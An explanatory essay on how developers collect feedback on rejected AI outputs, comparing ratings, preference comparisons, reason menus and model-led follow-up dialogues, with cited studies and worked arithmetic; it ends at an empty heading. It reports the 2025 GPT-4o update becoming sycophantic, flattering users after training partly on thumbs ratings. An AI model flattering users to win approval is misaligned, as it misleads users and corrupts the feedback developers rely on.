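# Asking users why an AI output failed: follow-up dialogues compared with ratings and preference comparisons

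## Three ways to record that an AI output was wrong

Developers of generative AI use feedback from users to find and correct faults in models already in use. Most of this feedback concerns language models, which write text in response to requests and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can collect it in three forms. A *binary rating* is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single output. A *side-by-side comparison* is a choice of the better of two outputs to the same request. A *follow-up dialogue* is a short conversation that a language model starts after a user rejects an output, to ask what was wrong with it and what the user had wanted. The user's answer, in their own words, is called an *explanation*.

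The *target model* wrote the output, and the *interviewer model* asks the user about it. The two may be the same program running under different instructions. *Preference data* are ratings or comparisons that a developer gathers in bulk to train or rank models.

The example used throughout is invented. A tenant whose boiler has broken down asks a model for an email to the landlord, then rejects the draft. The rejection has four possible causes, and the developer, who has seen many drafts of this kind, can roughly estimate the probability of each before asking anyone.

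| Possible cause of the rejection | Probability | What the developer might change |
|---|---|---|
| The tone is too soft | 0.4 | How firmly the model writes complaints |
| The date of an earlier complaint is missing | 0.3 | Whether the model looks for such facts, or asks for them |
| The draft asks for a rent reduction instead of a repair | 0.2 | How the model reads the request |
| The draft is too long | 0.1 | The usual length of an email |

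The example assumes that each failure has exactly one cause, so the probabilities add up to 1. A real draft can be both limp and long-winded, but the simplification keeps the arithmetic easy. The causes need very different fixes, and a developer who always guesses "tone" will be wrong six times out of ten.

### What each form records

A thumbs-down on the boiler email is recorded as a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) defines such a signal as a function that assigns 0 or 1 to a response in its context. This definition also covers a heart emoji or whether the user comes back the next day, but "binary rating" here means only an explicit thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

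According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a help page for Claude users, when a user clicks either thumb, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. A developer can then read the request and the draft alongside the rating, and may well spot a rent reduction that nobody asked for. It is much harder to tell from the record whether the tone was too soft for this particular landlord.

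Side-by-side comparisons come from paid labellers and from ordinary users, since ChatGPT and other products sometimes show users two answers at once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes several layouts. Some let people declare a tie, and others offer a scale of five or eight steps, from strongly preferring one output to strongly preferring the other. Developers often discard the strength of the preference. An early Anthropic project, for example, used the eight-step scale but reduced each answer to a bare choice before training. A choice is also relative. If the tenant picks a firmer draft over the soft one, the developer learns something about tone, provided the drafts differ in little else, but doesn't learn whether the tenant would send either.

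A menu of reasons gives more detail than a rating and less than a conversation, and it works for the faults its designer thought of. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a public chatbot from Meta that responded to a thumbs-down with a list of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, or other. The tenant whose draft asks for a rent reduction could tick "off topic". Someone who found the email too soft or too long would have to choose "other", and those two causes make up half the probability in the example.

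A follow-up dialogue has no such list, and each answer can shape the next question. Suppose the tenant says the email is no use with this landlord. The interviewer model can then ask what would happen if the tenant sent it. The tenant may reply that the landlord ignored the last one too, which helps reveal that the email is missing a date. A question that asks for more detail on the previous answer is called a *probe*.

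The idea is older than today's chatbots. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) presented a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated how satisfied its partner was. When it seemed to have made a mistake, it asked what it could have said instead, but not why its reply was wrong. CLUE, an interviewer built on a language model, is closer to a follow-up dialogue. Liu, Wang and colleagues described it in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025). It questions people directly after a chat, has the chat log, and follows up on their replies, but it asks about the whole session rather than one rejected output. Anthropic's model-led interviews with 80,508 people are less similar still, because they asked about hopes and worries over AI in general.

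### Ranking, training and repair

The best form for a developer depends on what the feedback is for. One use is to rank models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how, before a release, a small number of users try the candidate model and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns in aggregate. If users reject fewer of the new model's outputs on comparable requests, the developer can prefer it without knowing why they rejected any of them.

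Repair is different because it requires knowing what to change. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study with eBay, reviewed the feedback tools that companies now offer. The tools were often hard to find or unclearly worded, and designers had often given little thought to what users gain by answering. The study also notes that little guidance exists on collecting input that a product team can act on. A rising count of thumbs-down on landlord emails would alert such a team to a problem but wouldn't show which of the four rows of the table applied.

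Training, the remaining use, needs many judgments in a uniform format, and preference data have been used for it much longer than the alternatives. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. People then compare its outputs, and the developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that reads a request and an output and returns a score. This training, which usually relies on a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, adjusts the reward model so that the outputs people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Finally, the language model writes many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.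 Since the reward model does the scoring, the developer can use a limited number of human choices to grade any number of new outputs without anyone having to read them.

If tenants keep choosing firm emails over soft ones, firm emails will score higher and the model will learn to write more firmly without anyone writing an instruction to be firmer. But the reward model can pick up on other features the chosen emails share. If the firm emails also happened to be short, it may reward brevity instead. To guard against this, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) filtered their pairs for differences in length and number of emojis when they trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (*CharacterFlywheel*).

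One variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It is covered in a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Binary ratings can also be used in training. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. The updated model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI had made several changes at once, and it thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thinks that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The pre-release test meant to rank the model did not reveal the problem, because the users who tried the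 model liked it.

Meta's team relied less on ratings. Its main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators, because signals from users stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Nie and colleagues explored written comments among other user signals, but for most signals they trained a classifier to predict only whether the signal would occur. Handled that way, a tenant's careful paragraph about the landlord counts the same as the word "bad". Someone has to turn an explanation into a score, a comparison, a test or a corrected output before this kind of training can use it.

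### Four things an explanation can contain

How an explanation can be used depends on what it contains. The tenant might write: "He'll just ignore this. I need the heating back before the weekend. It's far too polite. Say that I'll call the council if nobody comes by Friday." The first sentence gives the *symptom*, the problem the user noticed. The second gives the *intent*, what the user wants the email to achieve. The third gives the *presumed cause*, the feature of the draft that the user holds responsible. The fourth describes the *wanted output*.

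The cause is only "presumed" because the tenant may be wrong about what put them off. It also lies in the draft, not in the model. The tenant cannot know why the model wrote so meekly, which could be due to its training, its instructions or a fact it never received. Software engineers have long had the same problem with bug reports. *BURT* (2023), which presents a chatbot for reporting faults in apps, attributes poor reports largely to the gap between what reporters know and what developers need. A good report gives the observed behaviour, the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce the fault. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) proposes that a language model collect these details through follow-up questions and compile them into a structured report.

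A *failure record* is the equivalent of a bug report for a rejected AI output. It holds the request, the output and the four parts of the explanation. The saved conversation largely replaces the bug report's steps to reproduce. A bug report has no separate field for intent, which may be the most useful part of the explanation for open-ended writing.

The reason is that people often ask for something that will not get them what they want. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang et al., 2026) contains 8,115 such requests. In one, a home baker asks how to thicken icing that keeps sliding off cupcakes, when the real problem is that the cupcakes are still warm. The models tested scored 0.75 to 0.92 on answering the literal request but only 0.33 to 0.71 on serving the underlying goal. A user who rejects an output can make the same kind of mistake when explaining why. The tenant may demand a shorter email when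 giving the date of the first complaint is most likely to bring a plumber. A developer who records only the output the tenant asked for will train the model to be brief.

Many explanations contain fewer than four parts. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites "The flow is not natural" and "wrong" as typical of what people write to chatbots. For their experiments in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) generated feedback at three levels of detail: how to fix the response, what the problem is, or only that the response is wrong, which gives no more information than a thumbs-down.

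Even a complete explanation may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and afterwards objects that it should have been vegan. That correction is right for this user but shouldn't be applied to everyone who asks for a pasta recipe. When they had a model sort complaints from real conversations, it judged that 47.9% should apply to all users with the same question. The tenant's "too polite" could be general or specific to this case, since the model may write weak complaint letters for everyone, or this landlord may have already ignored two letters. A developer can tell which from the tenant's intent and circumstances.

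### Questions before the output and complaints without a question

A model can also question the user before it writes anything. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a model ask people about their tastes and requirements and then predict their decisions. Unlike in a follow-up dialogue, the user answers these questions before seeing a response, which affects what they are able to say. Sharma and colleagues describe prompts as an attempt to prevent errors and feedback as a judgment on an existing response. If the model had asked beforehand about earlier complaints, the tenant could have supplied the date. The tone would have been harder to specify, since few people can say how firm an email should be until they have read one that is too soft.

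*Naturally occurring feedback* consists of the corrections and complaints that users write unprompted in response to a model's output, such as "No, I want it repaired, I don't want money off". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, manually searched a sample of 300 chats and found 101 instances. In 37 of them the user repeated or rephrased the request, so a developer would have to infer the fault by comparing the two wordings. In another 24 the user asked for clarification, in 13 they pointed out an error without correcting it, and in 9 they gave praise. Users both pointed out an error and said what was wrong or how to fix it in only 18.

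Feedback that users type during a chat takes no extra attention from them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses chat logs because asking people directly can disrupt what they are doing. But from the logs alone, the developer gets only what the user chose to type and can't ask for more detail. An interviewer model can ask follow-up questions when a user types "that's wrong", since the user has already stopped to complain.

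## What ratings and comparisons reveal, and what they leave out

Developers can learn a good deal from ratings and preference comparisons without asking follow-up questions. Users can provide them with almost no effort, and developers can total them automatically and use them directly in training. These responses mostly don't show why users chose as they did, but developers can infer some of the reasons by carefully choosing which outputs to compare.

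### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, on which most reward models rely, turns choices into scores. It gives every output a score, r, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring output A to output B depends on the gap between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two landlord emails have the same score, the formula gives 0.5. If the firm draft scores one point more than the soft one, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so about 73 tenants in 100 would pick the firm draft. A gap of two points gives 0.88. Developers start with the choices and use the formula to find the scores that make those choices most probable. A reward model learns to compute the score from the text.

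The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. The scores can therefore rank two drafts, but neither they nor the choices behind them can show whether either draft is good enough to send. A binary rating does show this, since a thumbs-down rejects the draft outright.

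*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula:

- A single number captures everything that matters about an output.
- Only the difference between two scores affects the choice.
- Preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Each choice is independent of the others, whoever makes it.

Real choices often break these assumptions. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain that preferences can run in a circle when different features decide different comparisons. Suppose 70% of tenants prefer draft A to B for its tone, 70% prefer B to C for its date, and 70% prefer C to A for its length. The best-fitting scores are then equal for all three drafts, so the model predicts a 50–50 split in every pair instead of the actual 70–30.

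Disagreement between people causes a different error. Suppose the firm draft is one point better for six tenants in ten. The other four live in the landlord's own house, where a threatening letter would leave each of them five points worse off. On average the firm draft does harm (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4), yet it wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that whenever choices depend on circumstances the learner cannot observe, the model ranks outputs by their average chance of winning, not by how much good they do.

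Such minorities can be sizeable. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which annotators as a group strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, and estimated that 18% of them tended to prefer paragraphs. They could estimate this because the dataset recorded who made each choice. According to Raheja and Pochhi, pairwise choices alone do not reveal which types of people a crowd contains, and finding out requires rankings of three or more outputs.

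### A public comparison platform

Developers put up with these faults because comparisons are convenient. Most people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to score each one consistently. Some training methods also don't require anyone to interpret written feedback. Direct preference optimisation, described earlier, needs only the pairs, and a related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only outputs that someone has labelled good or bad.

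The French government collects comparisons on a large scale through a public website called compar:IA (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). A visitor types any request and reads answers from two anonymous language models side by side. They can continue the conversation, react to individual messages, or vote for the better conversation overall. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only afterwards, so a famous name can't sway the vote.

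The site doesn't require an account or pay its users. Between October 2024 and 7 February 2026, it collected more than 600,000 requests and 250,000 votes, mostly in French. The team discards about 5% of conversations because they seem to contain personal data, and publishes the rest. It also publishes a ranking of the AI models, which it computes with Bradley-Terry models and updates every week.

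Termignon and colleagues call the ranking indicative because it depends on who visits the site and what they ask. Schools and universities use it heavily, and science and education account for nearly a third of requests, so a model that writes poor letters to landlords could still rank near the top. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that rankings of this type can also depend on very few votes. The data's terms of use allow only analysis and evaluation of the answers from proprietary models and some open ones, so those answers can't be used for training.

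### How much a rating can reveal

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty of a question is the sum of p × log2(1/p) over its possible answers, where p is the probability of each answer. If 5% of ratings are thumbs-down, a single rating carries 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074 = 0.29 bits on average. The figure is low because the developer nearly always sees the thumbs-up they expected. A comparison between two evenly matched drafts carries one bit, and a comparison in which one draft has a 73% chance of being preferred carries 0.84. These figures are upper limits because people do not always give the same answer when asked twice.

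Little of this information concerns the cause. In the landlord example, the uncertainty about the cause is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.85 bits. Suppose the four probabilities describe how common each fault is among flawed drafts, and tenants reject a draft equally often whichever fault it has. A thumbs-down then leaves all four probabilities unchanged, so the uncertainty is still 1.85 bits. A thousand more would make the developer more confident that something is wrong with these emails, but wouldn't help identify the fault.

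The result changes little even if some faults annoy people more than others. Suppose tenants are twice as likely to reject a draft that asks for a rent reduction as one with a different fault. After a thumbs-down, the probability that the rent request was the cause rises from 0.2 to 0.33, equal to the probability for tone. The developer has learned something useful, but the total uncertainty is 1.86 bits, slightly higher than before.

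This calculation covers only the rating. A developer can learn more from the saved conversation and can look for patterns by comparing rejection rates across thousands of drafts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A thumbs-up also doesn't reveal the user's reason, because users may click it when an answer is right or when it flatters them. This can mislead a company deciding whether to release a model, as happened when OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on such ratings.

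According to OpenAI, the automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good before the release, as did the A/B test, the small trial with users described earlier. But a few expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and it had no pre-release test for it. The company decided to release the model on the basis of the favourable test results, despite the testers' doubts.

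Two days after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended and changed the model's standing instructions that night. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and said it would let qualitative concerns block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback before a launch.

The case is only moderate evidence against ratings because OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes in the update. The testers' remarks were also too vague to act on. "Slightly off" does not identify what was wrong, so someone would have had to ask which replies felt off and what was odd about them.

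### Pairs that isolate a cause

A developer can sometimes find out why an output failed without asking the user to explain. For example, the developer could make the tone of the rejected email firmer, change nothing else, and have the tenant choose between the two versions. If the tenant prefers the firmer one, tone was the problem.

In the example, the tenant picks the firmer version with probability 0.4. Otherwise the tenant declares a tie, because both drafts still have the real fault. That answer provides 0.97 bits of information, more than half of the uncertainty about the cause. After a tie, a second pair can test the date and a third can test the request for a repair. On average, it takes 1.9 pairs to identify the cause. Without the option to declare a tie, tenants with some other complaint have to pick at random, and the first pair provides only 0.28 bits.

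*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used paired responses to look for faults in reward models. For each of several features, including length, jargon and sycophancy, the researchers took 100 requests and paired a response to each with a version altered in that feature. Participants chose the better response or declared a tie. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because many required specialist knowledge. In one example, they preferred a response with specific technical detail, while the reward model gave a higher score to a vague one that listed many broad points.

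Social scientists often vary several features at once in conjoint experiments. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that respondents choose between profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes the researcher has set at random. A developer could do the same with emails that are firm or soft, dated or undated, long or short. Because the developer would randomize each feature separately, firm emails would be no shorter than soft ones on average, and any difference in how often users choose them would be due to tone. However, the result is an average over many people, so it doesn't show why this tenant rejected this draft.

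Both designs require the developer to think of the feature in advance and to be able to write both versions. In the tenant's case, the model can't write the dated email because it doesn't have the date of the first complaint. It could leave a blank, and the tenant's choice would show whether they wanted a date, but someone would still have to ask when the first complaint was made.

### Inferring reasons afterwards

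Most preference data come from pairs that differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes mattered and that alphabetical order did not. A standard Bradley-Terry model lacks the background knowledge behind that assumption, so it treats every difference as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

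Language models can supply some of the reasons that comparisons leave out. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) showed a model pairs of outputs, one pair at a time, along with which output had been chosen. The model proposed rules that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". They grouped similar rules, kept one from each group, and had a model decide which output each rule favoured in every pair. The rules that best matched the real choices formed a short list, or "constitution". To check the list, they gave it to an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades outputs or chooses between them, and counted how many of the original choices the judge reproduced.

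In one test, researchers reversed every label in a dataset, so that the correct rules contradicted the judge's usual choices. With a constitution drawn from 65 pairs, the judge agreed with 66% of the reversed choices in new pairs, up from 27% without it. Individual rules predict choices much less well on real data. On Chatbot Arena, a public comparison website now known as Arena, a rule favouring overly long responses matched about 57% of the choices to which it applied. This reveals a bias in the dataset as a whole, but the rule is a poor guide to any single choice.

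Movva and colleagues convert each of the two outputs in a comparison into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, describes the difference using a few of 32 recurring features, which a language model puts into words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an output's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length. With about four features per pair, the method's improvement over guessing was 67% of a full reward model's.

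A developer can act on the results without asking the voters anything. On Chatbot Arena, refusing the user's request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and people often voted for an unsafe answer over a proper refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs that showed this preference against refusals most strongly, then trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

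The inferred reasons also overlap with the reasons people give. Some annotators had written down why they chose a response, and the method never used those notes. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the notes matched at least one feature the method found in the pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the rest. Some of the unmatched notes were probably too brief or muddled to match anything, and others may have given reasons that the method missed.

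Both methods find correlations. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, and that none of them proves what an annotator was thinking. Movva and colleagues found that responses mentioning sustainability were 34 points less likely to win in one dataset. When the researchers read the examples, the more likely explanation was that sustainability had nothing to do with the requests. Indifference to the environment was less likely, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves on the left or in the centre politically. A comment from one annotator, such as "I didn't ask about that", would have made the reason clear sooner.

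Some reasons don't appear in the data. If every email in a dataset is equally polite, the data can't show whether politeness matters to users. Factual errors are also hard to detect this way, because the numbers that represent a text's meaning are unlikely to indicate whether it is correct, and Movva and colleagues left out requests with objectively right answers. The data also omit the tenant's circumstances, so analyzing the two drafts can't reveal that the landlord ignored the last letter.

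Other researchers look for reasons inside the models. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose scores a developer can trace to features with readable descriptions. These features explain the model's score, but the tenant may have had different reasons. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used similar features to see what preference training encourages. They switched off groups of features in two trained models and measured how much worse each model met its training goal. In the smaller model, style and formatting features mattered about 37 times as much, per feature, as features for concepts such as honesty and safety. In the larger model, they mattered about six times as much. The preference labels in this study came from another reward model, so the result may not apply to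 human choices.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that, among answers to clinical questions, those with higher preference scores tended to do worse on safety, and that the winning answers were longer. Even if a developer correctly infers why an answer was preferred, the reason may be one that the developer should not train on.

### Menus, text boxes and questions about features

A developer can also ask for a reason with a menu, which gives more detail than a rating and takes less effort than a conversation. How much a menu reveals depends on its options, as with BlenderBot 3's menu, described earlier. If a tenant whose complaint is the missing date ticks "nonsensical or incorrect", the menu resolves 1.49 of the 1.85 bits of uncertainty. If that tenant ticks "other", it resolves only 0.72. A menu with options for tone, missing facts, misread requests and length would resolve all 1.85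 bits, but the developer would still learn only that a fact was missing, not which one.

Many products add a text box. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance for interface designers, recommends that a thumbs-down open a small window with a question, a set of options and an optional comment box. It advises designers to let users dismiss the window and to ask few questions, because the answers help the product team rather than the person answering. The box can capture reasons designers didn't foresee, but if the tenant types "useless", the developer can't ask what they meant.

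Developers can also ask users which features decided their choice. Rating both outputs on every feature is laborious, and Zhang and colleagues note that such ratings cost more and vary more between annotators. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people to name only the features that mattered and assumed that the rest did not. If a tenant prefers draft A because it is firmer, the developer can swap the lengths of the two drafts and assume that the tenant would still choose A. Three unmentioned features can be swapped in seven combinations, so one answer yields eight training pairs, including the original. If the date also mattered but the tenant forgot to mention it, some of the extra pairs will be wrong.

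In their simulations, which involved choosing mushrooms by colour, smell and other features, this method needed fewer comparisons than plain choices to learn what was wanted. They then tried it with three groups of 12 people. Naming the important features did not take significantly longer than simply choosing, though with such small groups, a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Comparing every feature did take significantly longer. The participants also worked from preferences the researchers had given them, so they knew the right reasons in advance, unlike a tenant who has to work out why an email feels wrong.

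Wojtowicz and colleagues tested people's own preferences. After each choice, they showed participants three reasons their model had inferred and let them correct these. In one version, people kept or removed each reason, and in another they adjusted it on a five-step scale. The researchers then measured how well the model predicted unseen choices with and without the corrections.

| Task | Participants in the whole study | Gain from keeping or removing reasons | Gain from adjusting them on a scale |
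|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 450 | 4.5 percentage points | 2.3 points |
| Films | 449 | None (−0.7 points) | 2.6 points |

The corrections helped most after the first few choices, when the model had little other information, and helped less as choices accumulated. For films, people who kept or removed reasons clearly preferred the corrected summary of their tastes, even though it predicted their choices no better. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that a stated reason is the real one.

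AI responses may also be harder to cover with a fixed list of reasons. The 15 features the method found for them captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 14 to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test the list of features for AI responses with people.

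## Why users rarely explain a rejection, and when to ask

Most users who dislike an output never say why. Sharma and colleagues cite a count of about a million ChatGPT conversations, only 3.9% of which contained any feedback. They first studied why users give so little feedback, then tested whether a different interface would help.

### What users do instead of explaining

The first study used half-hour interviews with 16 people about chatbot conversations that had gone wrong. Eleven came from technology companies or universities and used chatbots for demanding work such as coding and research. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, mostly wanted facts, recommendations or help with things like photos.

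The most common complaint, from 10 of the 16, was that the chatbot had lost track of the task. Experienced users usually sent the request again or reworded it, which one put down to "sheer laziness". Some broke the task into smaller steps. If that failed, they restarted the conversation, tried another model, or accepted a poor answer and fixed it by hand. One user stops giving feedback after a chatbot gets basic things wrong more than twice, and another abandons the task after 15 to 20 minutes.

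The inexperienced users were especially likely to give up. Some hadn't known they could correct a chatbot, and one said of ChatGPT that "it never asked me to". Only a handful of people were describing their own habits, but their accounts suggest that follow-up dialogues could help, because a question would show users that they can correct the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues group the obstacles into four barriers, which they derived from the interviews with experienced users. They drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people cooperate by being relevant, truthful and clear, and by giving the right amount of information. At each barrier, a fault in the model's output leads the user to give worse feedback, which makes the next output worse too.

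| Barrier | Fault in the output | What users do |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | It drifts from the goal or ignores a constraint | Restart the chat or do the task themselves |
| Verifiability | It contains invented facts or sources | Skim it and accept it unchecked |
| Communication | It apologizes and repeats the mistake, without a clarifying question | Complain vaguely, because they can't put the problem into words |
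| Informativeness | It leaves things out or changes things nobody mentioned | Type "try again" and add no detail |

An interviewer model could help most with the last two. Several participants could tell that an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why, and a good follow-up question might help them do so. The model can help much less with verifiability. A tenant who doesn't notice that the draft cites a non-existent housing law has no reason to reject it, so the dialogue never starts.

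### FeedbackGPT

For the second study, the researchers built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface running on GPT-4o. It adds seven aids to an ordinary chat window:

- Highlights and comments let users attach feedback to a particular passage.
- Undo and redo buttons take them back to an earlier point in the conversation.
- A "feedback huddle" opens a panel in which the model asks short questions until a vague complaint becomes a specific instruction.
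- Quick actions turn instructions that people often repeat into buttons.
- Feedback evaluation suggests improvements to a message before the user sends it.
- An explanation button makes the model describe how it interpreted the feedback.
- A split view shows two versions of a response side by side.

The huddle comes closest to a follow-up dialogue, but the user has to open it, and the answers help improve the current text instead of informing a developer.

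Twenty people each completed two writing tasks, one with FeedbackGPT and one with ordinary ChatGPT, in random order, with at least 20 minutes for each. The tasks, such as a fellowship application or a plan for improving a neighbourhood, drew on personal experience, so the model needed information that only the participant had. The researchers coded every message in which a participant judged, corrected or guided the model's work.

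| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback that refers to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% | Yes |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 65.9% | 90.6% | Yes |
| Clearly worded feedback | 77.6% | 84.9% | No |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 | Yes |
| Participants' rating of the output, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 | No |
| Participants' rating of their productivity, out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 | No |

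The aids made feedback more specific and kept it closer to the goal. They didn't make it reliably clearer, and people still wrote things like "Need one more version". Nine of the 20 felt the burden of finding the right feedback was still on them.

I expect developers to like these results more than users would. The participants wrote more than twice as much but rated the finished text about the same, so they have little reason to keep writing that much after the study. With only 20 participants, though, a modest improvement in the output could have gone unnoticed.

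The study also tested all seven aids together, so it can't show how much the huddle contributed, though one participant said the huddle was "basically prompting me for details". Some of the extra characters may also have been the model's own text, because FeedbackGPT added highlighted passages to the user's message.

### Signals that a user has rejected an output

A thumbs-down is the clearest trigger for a follow-up dialogue, but few people click any feedback button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart. The rate for thumbs-down may differ, but this suggests that a developer who waits for clicks would collect little feedback.

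Other signals are more common and more ambiguous. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counts a request to "try again" as implicit negative feedback. It often is, but some people just want a second version to choose from. A tenant who rewords the request may have disliked the draft or remembered something to add.

The best public evidence on such signals comes from programming. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, models that edit files and run commands on their own. The programmers had installed a tool that logs each session and tracks which lines of the saved code the agent wrote. A language model sorted the users' prompts into four groups:

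- A *correction* redirects the agent or supplies something it lacked.
- A *rejection* refuses or undoes the work without saying what would be right.
- A *failure report* says that the result doesn't work.
- Anything else counts as carrying on normally.

In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users objected in one of the first three ways after about 46% of prompts. They interrupted the agent's work after about another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

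This doesn't mean that the agent failed half the time, because corrections include changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". The model that sorted the prompts also made mistakes, agreeing with human labels on whether a prompt was an objection in 79 of 100 test cases.

Deleted code is another signal. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the programmers' saved changes, and the programmers deleted about 30%. In 92 of the 100 deletions that Baumann and colleagues checked, the code didn't come back in any form. A deletion is therefore fairly good evidence that the programmer didn't want the code, but it doesn't show why. The code may have been faulty, unnecessary or just an experiment.

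A developer who can ask only a few questions can learn more by asking after a bare "undo that", an interruption or a silent deletion than after a correction, which already contains much of what an explanation would. The timing of an interruption can also show what to ask about. Claude Code can present a plan before it changes any files, and the step that ends the planning made up 0.1% of all the agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Someone who stops the agent there is probably objecting to the plan, so a question about the plan would be more useful than one about the code.

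### Failures without a signal

Some users leave without explaining why. The logging tool behind SWE-chat saves a session only if the programmer keeps some of the work, so the dataset excludes sessions that users abandon completely. The recorded sessions have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2.

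Ordinary chats have the same problem. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used language models to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models found failures in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. Many of the conversations were a single request and reply, so there was no later message in which the user could complain. Among longer conversations with failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem in 50%.

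These verdicts come from models reading transcripts, and some of the people who left may have been satisfied. The failure rate also fell from 41.7% to under 10% when current models answered 2,000 of the old requests. Potts and Sudhof report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this result was almost inevitable because the test used only single requests with no user reply.

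The users who do complain are also unusual. A second study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), used a model to grade users' skill in about 21,000 conversations. It found failures in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations, partly because they attempted harder tasks, and in 24% of the least skilled users'. The most skilled users made 59% of their failures visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled. Multiplying these figures gives a visible failure in about 38 of every 100 conversations for the most skilled users and 3 of every 100 for the least skilled.

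A developer who asks only people who complain will therefore hear from experts far out of proportion to their numbers. Part of the gap comes from the method, since the model counted pushing back and refining the output as signs of skill. Even so, the collected explanations will leave out people like the novice who copied out a weak letter to the landlord and never returned.

### Asking at once or later

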